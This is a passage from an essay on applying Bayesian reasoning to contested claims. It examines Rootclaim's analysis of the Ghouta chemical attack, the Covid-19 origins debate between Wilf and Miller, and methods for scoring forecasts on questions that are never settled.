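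The result then depends almost entirely on the launch location. Rootclaim traces the rockets to a field in rebel territory and gives this evidence a likelihood ratio of about 30 in favour of rebel responsibility. Without it, the probability that the army was responsible would be 53%. Part of the case for the field is that its terrain matches the videos, which Rootclaim had already counted as evidence with a ratio of 8. The field was also close to army positions, so a fairly small error in estimating the rockets' range or direction could greatly change the result.

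The type of rocket has no effect in Rootclaim's analysis, because rebels could have stolen some from the army. If the rockets were ten times as likely to appear in an army attack as in a rebel one, the final probability that the army was responsible would be 27%. If we also cut the ratio for the launch location to 5, that probability would be 69%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about two items are enough to reverse the answer, although our figures are as open to objection as Rootclaim's.

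Rootclaim replies that the early case against the army was faulty because the rockets could not have reached Ghouta from the army base that investigators first suspected, and because the UN's calculations of their paths contained errors. In June 2021 it added that the videos had proved authentic and that seven trajectories, worked out from images of the impact sites, crossed at the field. It declared the issue closed and said it no longer needed a probabilistic analysis. If this is right, it is strong evidence, but it doesn't count as a test of the method because Rootclaim was judging its own conclusion.

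### The Covid-19 debate

Wilf also offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions, one of which was that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, who thought the virus had spread from animals at the city's Huanan market, accepted. They debated on video for about 15 hours before two judges, scientists with relevant expertise. In early 2024 both judges decided for Miller.

The debate over the virus's origin is relevant here mainly for its dispute about how to use Bayes' rule. Miller argued that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, the outbreak had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the market, since about that share of Wuhan's people worked there. Wilf replied that figures so extreme are rarely justified outside well-understood fields. He compared them to billion-to-one odds for a DNA match, which leave out the much greater chance that the testing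 laboratory made a mistake or somebody framed the suspect.

He also pointed out that 1 in 10,000 is only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. He put the other, the chance that a natural outbreak would first appear at that market, below 3%, so even with Miller's figure the ratio would be at most 300.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complains that he lost the debate because of this caution. He says his side deliberately moderated its numbers and Miller did not, so Miller's evidence looked stronger when the judges weighed the two together. The judges said they didn't base their verdicts on the calculations. One wrote 30,000 words before adding any numbers, and was "not convinced" that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate. The other thought such methods offer "legibility, not objectivity" and tend to hide intuition in the choice of data and values.

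Miller also showed a slide that multiplied about twenty improbable steps and reached odds of more than a trillion trillion to one. *Practically-A-Book Review* calls it "just awful", because the steps were probably related. According to the blog's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Miller didn't intend his most extreme odds to be taken seriously.

Moderating every number can also produce errors. Suppose someone lists 100 far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and gives each a 1% chance. The sun would then have only a 37% chance of rising. Wilf's warning is a good reason to distrust a ratio of 10,000, but we can't use it to decide whether to replace that ratio with 1,000 or 10.

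Another of his arguments is more useful. If an analysis contains 10,000-to-1 evidence for each side, then either a 1 in 10,000 coincidence has happened, whichever side is right, or the analysis contains a mistake, which is usually more likely. Such mistakes may arise partly because people notice coincidences first and calculate their probability afterwards. Some coincidences are likely to turn up by chance, as anomalies do in a large investigation, and *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* compares them to striking patterns in a shuffled deck of cards.

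Wilf, Miller, the two judges, the blog's author and another viewer all published their own calculations. The results differed by a factor of about 10²³. Without the two debaters' results, the rest still differed by a factor of 50, which is enough to turn a probability of 12% into 87%.

After the verdict, Rootclaim became more confident of a leak, and Weissman (2026) still considers a laboratory origin much more probable. The economist Andrew Levin (not the Levin who counted election interventions) multiplied four ratios in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* and got odds of 14,900 to 1 in favor of a leak. But a group of the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters put the chance of a natural origin at 75%.

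In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman said he didn't know whether Levin's result should convince a sensible person. He hadn't studied the biology, but he thought the likelihoods were more of a problem than the priors, because somebody has to decide what counts as data and "lab leak" covers several stories that predict different things. Zlotnick described a similar problem in 1970. "No invasion" could mean a quiet border or a campaign of threats that stops short of war, and troop movements are much more likely in the second case. "The state did it" can be just as vague unless we specify how involved the state was.

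### How to score claims nobody has settled

The debate had a verdict, but two judges can be wrong, so it is better evidence of who argued better than of where the virus came from. For covert operations, the obvious alternative is to wait for declassified files, confessions or court findings, which often take decades. Fisk's own article stayed secret until 1994. Justice Initiative (2020) summarised a criminal complaint about the Ghouta attack seven years after the attack, and a complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act. Prediction markets involve the same wait, because somebody has to decide the answer before a market like the one on Nord Stream can pay out.

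The claims that do get settled are also an unrepresentative sample. Records can prove that a state carried out an attack, but they rarely prove that it didn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 100 accusations are true, and that after some decades investigators have confirmed 15 of the true ones and disproved five of the false ones. A careful analyst had given every accusation a 30% chance, and a credulous one had given every accusation 75%. These are their average Brier scores, where lower is better:

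| Analyst | All 100 accusations | The 20 settled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (30%) | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Credulous (75%) | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Anyone who scored only the settled cases would pick the wrong analyst. We could correct for this by weighting each settled case by the number of true or false accusations it represents, which is two for a confirmed accusation and 14 for a disproved one. But we would need to know what share of true and false accusations get settled, which is as hard to find out as the detection rate.

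Researchers could instead give analysts cases that have since been solved, with the names changed and only the evidence available at the time. The CIA tried something similar with the Korean War. In its reconstruction, the probability of a large Chinese intervention rose from 10% in mid-September 1950 to 75% by mid-November. However, Chinese troops were already fighting in Korea by then, and the people who rated the evidence knew what had happened. A fairer test would use analysts who didn't recognise the case, and would include accusations that turned out to be false.

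Some checks don't require knowing whether the claims are true. An analyst's estimates shouldn't drift in a predictable direction as evidence arrives. For example, of the claims she puts at 20%, no more than a quarter should ever reach 80%. If more did, and her 80% figures were accurate, more than 20% of the claims would be true, so her first estimates must have been too low. This test can detect overreaction to leaks, but it misses analysts who never change their estimates.

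We can also check whether people who use the method independently get similar answers. *Practically-A-Book Review* suggests that Wilf train five people to his standard and have them analyse the same hard questions without comparing notes. They might all agree and still be wrong, but if their answers differed by a factor of 50, we would know that at least one of them was badly wrong without waiting for any archive to open.
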